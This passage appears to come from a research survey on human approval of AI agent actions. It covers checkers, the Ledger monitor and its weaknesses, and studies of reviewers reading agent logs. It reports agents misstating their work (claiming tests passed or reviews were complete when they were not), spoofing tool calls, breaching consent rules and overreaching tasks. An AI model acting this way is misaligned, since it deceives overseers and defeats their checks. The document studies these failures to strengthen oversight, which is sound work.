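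That last result shows why the schedule is unsuitable for payments. It minimises time and assumes the agent can redo any step it gets wrong, so a reliable agent would send the money first and the user would check afterwards. Zhou, Roy and colleagues leave mandatory checks on high-stakes actions to future work. Their model also has no term for errors the user misses, though participants in their first study failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. Its fourth assumption fails for the Northfield invoice, where the last step looks correct because an earlier one was wrong. The schedule is useful for the reversible work that leads up to a risky action, such as matching invoices or writing a plan, where finding a mistake late only wastes time.

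### Automatic checks before a person is asked

A program can inspect each proposed action and decide whether a person needs to see it. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trained a small language model to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse". The model reads the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and any notes on the user's preferences. Its training labels follow fourteen patterns. Five call for a question: a missing detail, unclear authority, an irreversible action with a large effect, an ambiguous target, and conditions the agent hasn't checked. Another five call for refusal, including stealing credentials and tampering with audit records.

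| | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, familiar services | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same services | 13.52% | 14.75% |
| Safety Sentry, unseen email service | 16.49% | 7.69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same email service | 11.54% | 20.51% |

The first column is the share of actions labelled "execute" that the model held for a person, and the second is the share labelled "ask" that it let through. The comparison favours Safety Sentry, because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same scheme as the test, while Opus 4.7 had only instructions. Two language models wrote the labels, and the researchers settled their disagreements and audited the test set.

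A third of the test actions called for a question, probably far more than in ordinary use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to convert error rates into the number of cases people must handle. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day, of which 20 should wait. At the rates for familiar services, Safety Sentry would send reviewers about 100 needless questions and at most 19 necessary ones. At the rate for the unseen service, the needless questions would rise to about 330.

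A single threshold adjusts the balance between unnecessary and missed questions without retraining the model. A higher threshold means more questions. The best balance came at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The notes on preferences are a weak point because they can contain permissions that no longer apply. In a small test, the share of missed questions rose to 12% when the notes were contradictory or outdated.

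*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, which checks fewer actions. It runs only before "write calls", which change something, and before the agent gives up or hands the customer to a person. Ordinary code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. JevAct sends a flagged action back to the agent with an explanation, without involving a person.

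In simulated telecom support, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents, from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain did not appear when a different model played the customer. In simulated airline bookings, four of six agents improved on the same measure and two got worse.

JevAct also misses many bad actions. In a test on 260 tool calls that would change airline data, its question-answering model caught 32 of the 101 wrong calls and mistakenly flagged 2 of the 159 right ones. The prepared questions couldn't catch 42 of the wrong calls, because the questions came from the airline's policy and these calls went against what the customer had asked for. Policy checks alone therefore can't replace a reviewer who compares the action with the customer's request.

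JevAct's check costs an estimated $0.0017 per airline task with GPT-4.1 as the agent, so it makes sense to run it on every write call, including those too small to justify a $5 review. After two flags, JevAct lets the agent's third attempt run unchecked so that the agent doesn't get stuck. For serious actions such as payments, the third attempt should go to a person instead.

### One action at a time or a whole batch

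A reviewer can approve each payment separately or approve a finished batch, such as all of Friday's invoices. Infrastructure teams already approve batches when they approve a plan of several changes. In a batch, reviewers can see totals and patterns that they would miss in single requests, such as ten payments to one supplier, but they can also overlook a bad item among many good ones.

Under the same assumptions as before, ten payments of $2,000 aren't worth reviewing individually, because each pause would cost $9.98 and prevent an expected loss of only $6.75. If one review of the whole batch costs $15 and a wrongful rejection still costs $40, the batch review costs about $20, including the expected cost of wrongful rejections. The expected loss from bad payments is $100, so the review is worthwhile if the reviewer catches at least a fifth of them. If a wrongful rejection holds up all ten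 payments and costs $400, the reviewer has to catch about 63%. The reviewer should therefore be able to remove one payment and release the rest.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors in large batches. In the study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues, each confirmation took 38% less time when people checked during the task, because they only had to consider the latest steps. A good unit for review is small enough for a person to understand as a whole, such as one supplier's invoices or one change to one database.

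Batch review only works if nothing irreversible happens before it. The agent can prepare ten payments and stop for approval, but if it sends each one as it goes, the reviewer can only audit them afterwards. If a later step depends on an irreversible earlier one, the earlier step needs its own pause. I would also review unusual items separately, starting with first payments to new accounts.

### Fixed rules or the agent's own judgement

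The evidence so far is against relying on an agent to decide when to ask for approval. Some designers prefer this to a fixed rule because an agent can take the context into account. A fixed rule is predictable but can't anticipate everything.

All ten models in Pochampally's tests stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. One asked in 47.5% of cases when judging actions but in only 4.2% when using tools. A model that gives sensible answers about when to ask may therefore still rarely ask when it carries out a task. The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written rules applied them with 97% to 100% accuracy.

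Following a rule over a long run seems to be harder. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients in a simulated health system. The agents read a guide on when they needed consent in 76% of runs, but 29% of those runs still included a breach, such as scheduling care without the patient's permission. Agents can break a rule they have read, which is one more reason to enforce it outside the model.

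Agents are also poor at estimating how likely they are to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and most models overestimated their own accuracy. Their willingness to escalate also varied widely, even within one model family. After training on worked cost calculations, one model made the right choice every time when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was. Without that figure, it was right about 84% of the time because it made up an accuracy estimate. It could apply the cost rule but needed to be given *p*. The study didn't test the largest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better.

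Rules that people write for themselves may block less overreach than case-by-case approval or automatic review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on each action individually, a second relied on automatic review, and a third first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The share of overreach blocked by the third group was 20 percentage points lower than in the first group and 14.5 points lower than in the second.

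The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which only postponed the decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Yan compared three complete designs, so the study can't show why this group approved more, but it does show that "ask" gives little protection when the person then says yes. When a company already knows the answer, it should write "allow" or "never" and keep "ask" for cases where something in the record could change the reviewer's decision.

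Software can enforce the fixed list, and the agent can still use its judgement to ask about anything else that seems doubtful, but it should have no power to skip a pause that the list requires. The listed actions then wait even if the agent asks too rarely, though the company loses some time if it asks too often.

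## What the reviewer needs to see

Human approval helps only if the reviewer sees information that could change their decision. A prompt that shows just the pending action often leaves that information out. In the auditor example from Hossain and colleagues, the user had told the agent to send "summary totals only", but nothing in the request to send report.csv gives the reviewer a reason to refuse.

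One entry in the full log reveals the problem by recording that the agent selected raw invoice rows for the file. But the reviewer has to notice that entry among the others, remember the restriction, and connect both to the file waiting to be sent.

To address this problem, Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen backed by a monitoring program. Every fact on the screen is also in the complete log, but the program selects the entries relevant to the pending action and connects them.

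### The Ledger's four principles

1. **Restate the instruction.** The screen quotes the user's restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the program that records the agent's calls, not from the agent's description. The software checks again if any of them changes after the review.
3. **State the combined effect.** Directly above the buttons, a short statement joins the action to its history: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor.
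4. **Link each claim to evidence.** The screen highlights the log entries behind the statement, and the reviewer can open them. If evidence is missing, the screen shows a gap.

The statement of the effect does not label the action a violation. Hossain and colleagues left that judgement to the reviewer, partly to keep their experiment fair. They compared Ledger users with people who read the same facts in a log, and a verdict would have given Ledger users an extra fact. Ledger users approved fewer bad requests, but the difference was uncertain. A commercial product could display the verdict too, but reviewers might follow it without checking.

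Even without a verdict from the monitor, the reviewer depends on its account of where the file came from. If that account is wrong, the reviewer sees a confidently worded false statement just above the "approve" button. Hossain and colleagues raise this risk and propose a study with deliberately wrong summaries to test whether reviewers catch them.

### How the monitor reaches a verdict

For every tool call, the monitor records the operation, its arguments, the files or accounts involved, the observed effects and the sources of the data. It uses these records to maintain a state that covers resources, recipients and permissions and includes a lineage graph. Each arrow in the graph means "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to".

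Write Lin(*z*) for the lineage of an item *z*, counting an original source as part of its own lineage. When the agent reads inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and writes a new item *z*′, the rule that *z*′ inherits the lineage of every input becomes

Lin(*z*′) ⊇ Lin(*z*₁) ∪ Lin(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ Lin(*z*ₖ)

For a proposed action *a*, the monitor works out the effect Φ(*S*, *a*) that the action would have in view of the earlier steps, and compares it with the user's policy *P*. The verdict *V*(*P*, *S*, *a*) is

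- **U (unknown)** if the lineage record for *a* is incomplete;
- **B (violation)** if Φ(*S*, *a*) violates *P*;
- **A (allowed)** otherwise.

For report.csv, Φ is sending the auditor a file derived from raw invoice rows. *P* permits sending only totals, so the verdict is B.

Lineage alone could not produce that verdict reliably. A genuine file of totals also derives from the raw rows, because the agent has to read them to add them up, so a monitor that refused every file derived from those rows would block what the user asked for. Hossain and colleagues therefore apply the policy to how the agent derived the file, which requires the recorder to distinguish adding rows up from copying them. If the agent does the work in its own script, the recorder may log only that the script read one file and wrote another.

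If the software tests the conditions in the order listed, an action with a gap in its record gets "unknown" even when the known part already shows a violation. The version that the researchers tested blocks the action in either case. But a reviewer may take "some evidence is missing" less seriously than "this would send raw rows", so the screen should display any known violation alongside the gap.

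For the invented Northfield payment, the monitor could return "allowed", because the lineage of account 4471 is complete and *P* may contain no rule about new bank details. The statement of the combined effect would still alert the reviewer by connecting the payment to the email, so it belongs on the screen even when the monitor finds no violation.

### How well the monitor worked

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without human reviewers. They wrote 36 pairs of tasks covering email and calendar work, cloud documents and procurement. Each pair had a harmless version and an attack version. They used 12 pairs to develop the monitor and 24 to test it.

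In the detection test, the monitor examined 120 points at which an action would violate the policy and 120 matching harmless points. It flagged 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. At the harmless points, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The cases were five scripted variants of each of the 24 test pairs, so they provide less evidence than 240 independent cases would.

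The other test measured what happened when the monitor could block actions. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, carried out the tasks. With every action approved, unsafe effects occurred in 52 of 120 attack runs for Llama and 58 of 120 for Qwen. When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen. The baseline is a reviewer who approves everything, so the monitor would prevent fewer unsafe effects if the reviewer were attentive.

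The researchers then removed parts of the monitor, or made its job harder, with Llama as the agent.

| Version | Cumulative violations detected (of 80) | False alarms (of 120) | Unsafe effects executed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage links | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| No cumulative state | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's policy | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Adaptive attacks | 60 | 5 | 12 |
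| Partial records | 51 | 8 | 8 |

Without cumulative state, the monitor misses four out of five cumulative violations. It is then in much the same position as a reviewer who sees only the pending action. Without the user's restriction, it does little better and raises three times as many false alarms. A general warning about "sensitive data" is therefore a poor substitute for quoting the user's restriction.

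With partial records, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80, but unsafe effects barely rose because the software also blocks unknown cases. As a result, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. A company that connects half its tools to the recorder should expect many legitimate requests to be held up.

Half of the test cases were violations. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were violations and the detection rates stayed the same, the monitor would stop about 67 requests, of which 9 would be violations. One person could review 67 requests properly. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest that the software could send the unknowns to a reviewer, with the missing evidence listed, instead of blocking them.

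### Why the agent's own summary is weak evidence

What agents write about their own work is incomplete and often wrong. This is a reason not to let the agent write the approval sheet, even though that would be less work and the agent writes clearly and has the whole run in its context.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures how much of an agent's run its final report covers. The data come from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between real developers and coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls. A session can leave three records: the agent's stated plan, a log of its tool calls, and its closing message to the user. The agent writes the plan and the message, while the surrounding software writes the log.

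The researchers used a language model to split each report into claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using fixed rules where possible and the model elsewhere. On average, 90.6% of the actions matched no claim. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

Much of this omission is harmless. A report that covered all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and few readers care about every file the agent opened. The low score on a second measure calls for the same caution, because it mostly reflects how short the reports are. A model tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone, as counts of six types of action, and scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. A reconstruction of four actions from a log of 59 can't score above 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59) = 0.13, even if all four are right.

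The comparison with the plan is more worrying for a reviewer. Let *R*, *P* and *L* now stand for the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log, and let LCS be the length of the longest sequence of steps that two of them share in the same order. The researchers calculate

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) ÷ |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) ÷ |*R*|

where |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. The median over 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not favour the plan in general. But the value rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and where they had departed furthest, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the log. A reviewer who relies on the agent's account may therefore be worst informed about the runs that went off course. With only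 about four claims per report the measure is coarse, and the direction of the trend is better supported than its size.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to have a model judge whether the log supported each claim, but they drew no conclusions from its verdicts because it agreed with a human coder on only 56% of 99 claims. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human accepted 36%. The hand-checked examples are still useful. In one, the agent reported "All tests pass", although it had only searched through the test files and never run them.

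In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The reports also came from SWE-chat sessions, so the two studies are not independent.

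False claims often accompany real work. In a separate set of 339 claims, drawn from cases where agents had backed down when users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the older version. A reviewer who saw a passing health check next to that report would have had little reason to doubt the claim.

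Reports can also conceal skipped work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks, including reviewing a cloud infrastructure configuration and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as reading it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates will be lower on easier tasks.

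The approval sheet should therefore draw on a record that the agent can't write to, since even a transcript is unsafe if the agent can alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. The Ledger assumes that attackers cannot modify its recorder, so a company has to run the recorder where the agent can't reach it.

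*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) separates the agent's own evidence, such as its reflections and tool inputs, from evidence from the environment, such as tool outputs. It compares both with the agent's next action, which indicates whether the agent is treating a requirement as settled. In the Northfield log, the agent next requests payment, so it is treating the account as confirmed. The supplier record counts as outside evidence because a tool returned it, even though the agent had written the number there itself. The sheet needs to mark tool outputs that repeat what the agent wrote earlier, and the lineage record makes this possible.

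### What even a complete log leaves out

A log can list all of an agent's calls correctly and still omit the assumptions behind them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium's website had a box to tick for Washington residents, which the agent consistently left blank, assuming that the family lived elsewhere. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the visitors were residents. The agent's assumption about residency depended on the layout of the web page, and no step in the log corresponded to that decision.

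Reviewers can also easily miss failed searches. When the agent couldn't find the aquarium's youth price, it often estimated one and carried on. Participants in the studies wanted to know what the agent had failed to find and which sources it had never opened. In response, the researchers designed a screen that lists the task's requirements, marks each as completed, unknown or contradicted, and lists the agent's assumptions separately. As in the Ledger, the "unknown" label is useful because reviewers need to respond differently to a missing price than to a wrong one.

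The researchers wrote those lists by hand. Software that has to find the same things in a long log will miss many of them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions, each containing a decision that the user later objected to. The models saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision and the log entries that revealed it. The best model found at least one of the right entries in only 61% of sessions. For three models reading the original logs, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Grouping each request with the actions and responses that followed it helped in most cases but did not close the gap.

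A more dependable way to find omissions is to compare the log with a fixed list of required checks. If the company requires a call to the supplier after every change of bank details, software can report when the log has no record of one. It couldn't infer from the log alone that somebody should have called. This method works only for omissions that somebody anticipated, but many of the important checks in payments and database work are well known.

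### An approval sheet for the supplier payment

Tsipursky's opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* recommends that an approval screen show the target system, recipient, exact change, affected records, money or data at stake, and consequences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests a colour to show how easily the user can undo the action, and a clear indication of what happens if nobody answers. Neither tests its list on reviewers.

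The sheet below applies these suggestions to the payment at entry 10 of the invented log. The last column gives the source for including each item, not the source of the item's contents. Items marked "proposal" have no source and follow from the weaknesses described above.

| Item | What the supervisor sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay the approved supplier invoices that fall due this week" | Hossain and colleagues |
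| Exact action | Pay Northfield Packaging £18,450, account ending 4471 | Hossain and colleagues; Tsipursky |
| Combined effect | The money would go to an account number that the agent copied from an email into the supplier record | Hossain and colleagues |
| Evidence | Links to entries 2, 3 and 8 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Requirements | Goods ordered and received: met. No earlier payment: met. Account belongs to supplier: **unknown** | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
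| Assumption | Northfield sent the email | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Undoing it | Difficult once the money has left | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| No answer | The payment stays on hold | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| Choices | Approve, refuse, ask a question, pass to someone else | Tsipursky |
| Changed values | Account was 2096 until this run; the last 14 payments went there | Proposal |
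| Independent support | Amount: purchase order. Account: none | Proposal |
| Required checks not in the log | Phone call to confirm new bank details | Proposal |
| How to settle it | Call Northfield on the number in the signed contract | Proposal |

A supervisor could see from this sheet, without reading the full log, that the payment should wait for the phone call. The phone number has to come from a document that predates the email, since a thief who sends false bank details can also send a false number.

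*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the earlier steps and the agent's reasons in an expandable panel. That is fine for supporting detail, but the origin of the account number has to be visible without a click, because the supervisor has no other reason to open the panel. Unknown requirements and changed values should appear above the satisfied requirements.

The guide also recommends a "modify" button, which this sheet leaves out because an edited payment needs a new checker.

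### An approval sheet for the database change

The shop's request to delete a column needs different evidence. The note that the column is empty comes from the agent's own plan, so it is only a claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking any claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. Here that action is the query that counted the filled rows, so the sheet should show the query, its result, the database it ran on and the time it ran.

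Those details matter because a check can have been run and still not support the claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ensure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code stopped early for tables whose keys already had a certain form, without ensuring that they had the indexes. In a case from Sun and colleagues, checks of a connection to an outside service passed because the software reused stored responses instead of contacting the service.

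The sheet shows what the engineer would see at 09:10 on Monday, with the deletion due at 22:00. The details are again invented.

| Item | What the engineer sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Remove the unused column from the orders table" | Hossain and colleagues |
| Exact action | The plan's commands in full; production database, orders table | Hossain and colleagues; Tsipursky |
| Combined effect | Deletes the column from all 4.1 million rows, with any values written to it before 22:00 | Hossain and colleagues |
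| Evidence that it is empty | Count on the production database, Friday 16:30: no filled rows | Hossain and colleagues; Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich |
| Requirements | Column empty: met on Friday, **unknown** now. No program uses it: **unknown** | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Assumption | Nobody starts using the column before 22:00 | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Searches | Shop's main code: no mention of the column. Other teams' code: not searched | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
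| Undoing it | Restoring last night's backup would lose today's orders | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| Age of the evidence | About 65 hours now, 77 at execution | Proposal |
| Other changes before 22:00 | New shipping service, noon, writes to the orders table | Proposal |
| Recovery copy | None; the plan could save the column's contents just before deletion | Proposal |
| Condition | Run only if a new count at 22:00 finds no filled rows | Proposal |

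The list of other changes gives the engineer a chance to find the problem before it happens. At 09:10 the column is still empty, and no database query would show that the shipping service will fill it with customs codes at noon. With the list, the engineer can ask the shipping team which columns its release will use. The row depends on teams recording which tables their releases touch. Where they don't, it should read "unknown", because an empty row would suggest that no other changes are planned.

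The recovery copy covers the remaining risk that the 22:00 count failed to run or was run on the wrong database, in which case the deletion would destroy 12,600 customs codes. With this copy of the column, taken just before deletion, the shop could put the codes back without restoring the whole database.

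## Experiments on reading agent logs

In a few experiments, most of them small, researchers have given people a record of an agent's work and asked them to judge it.

### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues compared their Ledger with three simpler approval screens. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice requests, each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement. Six requests were acceptable and six violated the user's instructions. The workflows had at most 12 steps, and each session took about 20 minutes.

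The simplest screen showed a short description of the action, and the next added the exact arguments of the tool call. The log screen also showed the user's original instruction and every earlier event in time order. The Ledger contained the same facts as the log screen but connected them to the pending action.

| Screen | Unsafe approvals | Legitimate approvals | Comprehension score | Median time |
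|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. With the full log instead of the short description, unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points and legitimate approvals by only 4.2, so the volunteers weren't just refusing more of everything. But the median decision took more than twice as long, and their workload ratings rose by more than half.

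Even with the full log, reviewers approved about a third of the bad requests. No workflow had more than 12 steps, so length doesn't explain this. The difficulty of connecting distant entries is at most part of the explanation, because reviewers also approved a quarter of the local violations (10 of 40), which are visible in the proposed call itself.

The screens in the last two rows of the table held the same facts, so the gap between them measures the Ledger's effect. After adjusting for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the Ledger changed unsafe approvals by −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. For every 100 bad requests, it might prevent almost 20 unsafe approvals or cause about four more. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is roughly a 90% chance that the Ledger reduces unsafe approvals.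 That is encouraging, but the estimate is too uncertain for a company to plan around the raw drop from 32.5% to 24.2%. The effect on legitimate approvals is just as unclear (−1.7 points, interval −10.9 to 7.5). The Ledger seemed to save about five seconds per decision, though the interval for that estimate only just excludes zero.

The Ledger made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. This is disappointing because assembling the history ought to help most in these cases, but 30 decisions per screen are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to convey a long chain, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. The Northfield payment involves such a chain, so its approval sheet should probably show each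 step separately.

### People checking a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was the agent's estimate of the youth price. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

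Simpler tasks went better. One of nine pizza orders went wrong. Its log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant had read the log and believed it. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the log itself was wrong. A screen showing the cart's contents from the shop's own page would have shown the mismatch.

These failures reflect both the person and the agent, since a participant could spot a mistake and still end up with a wrong answer. Two participants learned that the agent had made an assumption about residency and asked for the resident price, but the agent failed to find it.

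In the second study, participants only checked finished tasks. They decided whether each answer was correct with the help of one of three summaries that the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a "citation" summary linked a written explanation to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest to use, at about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others. Each percentage covers only about two dozen judgements, and each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

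Participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. For example, "Searched the official site, found the prices, added them up" could describe either a correct or an incorrect calculation.

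In the third study, twelve new participants compared the ordinary log with a new design, which was the screen of requirements and assumptions described earlier with each item linked to the relevant log entries. Each person judged four answers on each screen, two right and two wrong. With the new design, 37 of 48 judgements were correct (77%), compared with 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary log.

The counts behind the published averages make the result look even weaker. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary log and the new design, so they caught no more errors with the new design in this sample. The two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants who did find an error took 230 seconds on average with the new design, compared with 271 with the ordinary log.

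The new design also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log, though the interval around this effect only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks marking completed requirements caused the increase. They had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants then saw the false claim twice, once in the log and once beside a tick that seemed to confirm it.

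A checklist filled in from an independent record might do better, but nobody has tested this. A wrong "met" on the sheets proposed above for the supplier payment or the database change could still mislead a reviewer in the same way. The Ledger shows no ticks or verdicts, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than plain-log users' confidence did. Because the two experiments used different tasks, this is only weak evidence that reviewers do better without ticks or verdicts.

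Participants could use the browser freely and spent nearly four minutes on each answer, and many redid the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two screens. It is also far more checking than someone with a queue of payments to approve could do.

### Finding a fact and judging an action

A good display makes a log much faster to search. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people each saw ten excerpts from real coding sessions, five in VibeTrace and five in the coding tool's ordinary text log. For each excerpt, they answered a multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the text log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

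*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain for a dashboard that shows an agent's run as a timeline, an activity feed and a list of files. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two long research runs, such as how the agent had divided its time or which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with an existing dashboard. Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the existing dashboard, but one person's score of 50% on the existing dashboard accounts for part of that gap.

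These figures are not approval rates, because readers who are asked "Which step caused the build to fail?" already know that something failed and what to look for. AgentGUI's participants also got guidance on where the relevant information was. Nothing in the pending payment prompts a reviewer to ask where account 4471 in the Northfield log came from. If someone else asked, most people would find the email within a minute, and a diagram might cut that to twenty seconds.

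The answer to a quiz question is somewhere in the log, but the decisive fact about a payment may be something that didn't happen, such as a phone call to the supplier. Reviewers who have the facts must still compare them with an instruction or a rule. In the Ledger experiment, volunteers had everything they needed for that comparison on a short screen and still let through a third of the bad requests.

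People seem to use logs to look things up even when they aren't being quizzed. In a separate study, Yan and colleagues observed that eight experienced users at work usually went to the log with a specific question instead of reconstructing the whole run. Fast search helps answer such questions, but it does little to help reviewers catch a cumulative violation, because they have no reason to look anything up.

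Users' opinions of a display are weaker evidence. In *TraceView*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked five researchers to rate a graph view of software-repair logs. The median rating for whether it was more efficient than raw logs was 5 out of 5, but they didn't measure whether the researchers understood the logs any better. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study also liked the new design, but they missed as many errors with it as without it.

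### How well experts and models locate the faulty step

Experts who read logs closely might do better than volunteers. Several teams have asked annotators to mark the step at which an agent's run went wrong, then tested whether language models could find the same step. They measured agreement between annotators with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

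In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. The last column gives the share of runs in which the best general-purpose model picked exactly the annotated step.

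| Runs | Average length | Agreement between annotators | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (Qi and colleagues) | 29 steps | 0.91 | 52.5% |
| Long coding tasks (Qi and colleagues) | 120 steps | 0.67 | 17.4% |
| Coding tasks (Rahman and colleagues) | 28 steps | 0.73 overall | 26.8% |
| Computer use (Rahman and colleagues) | 33 steps | 0.73 overall | 32.3% |

Experts agree well on short logs and less well on long ones, and models do far worse than experts on both. *CatchBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 126 failed runs from Who&When, an older collection with human labels. Although the runs averaged only about nine steps, the best model, GPT-5.5, chose the human-labeled step 45% of the time.

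Raw agreement can overstate how consistently people identify errors in agent logs. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators checked 42 agent logs for 17 types of error. They gave the same answer 86.8% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. Most types of error are absent from most logs, so annotators who usually answer "absent" will often agree by chance.

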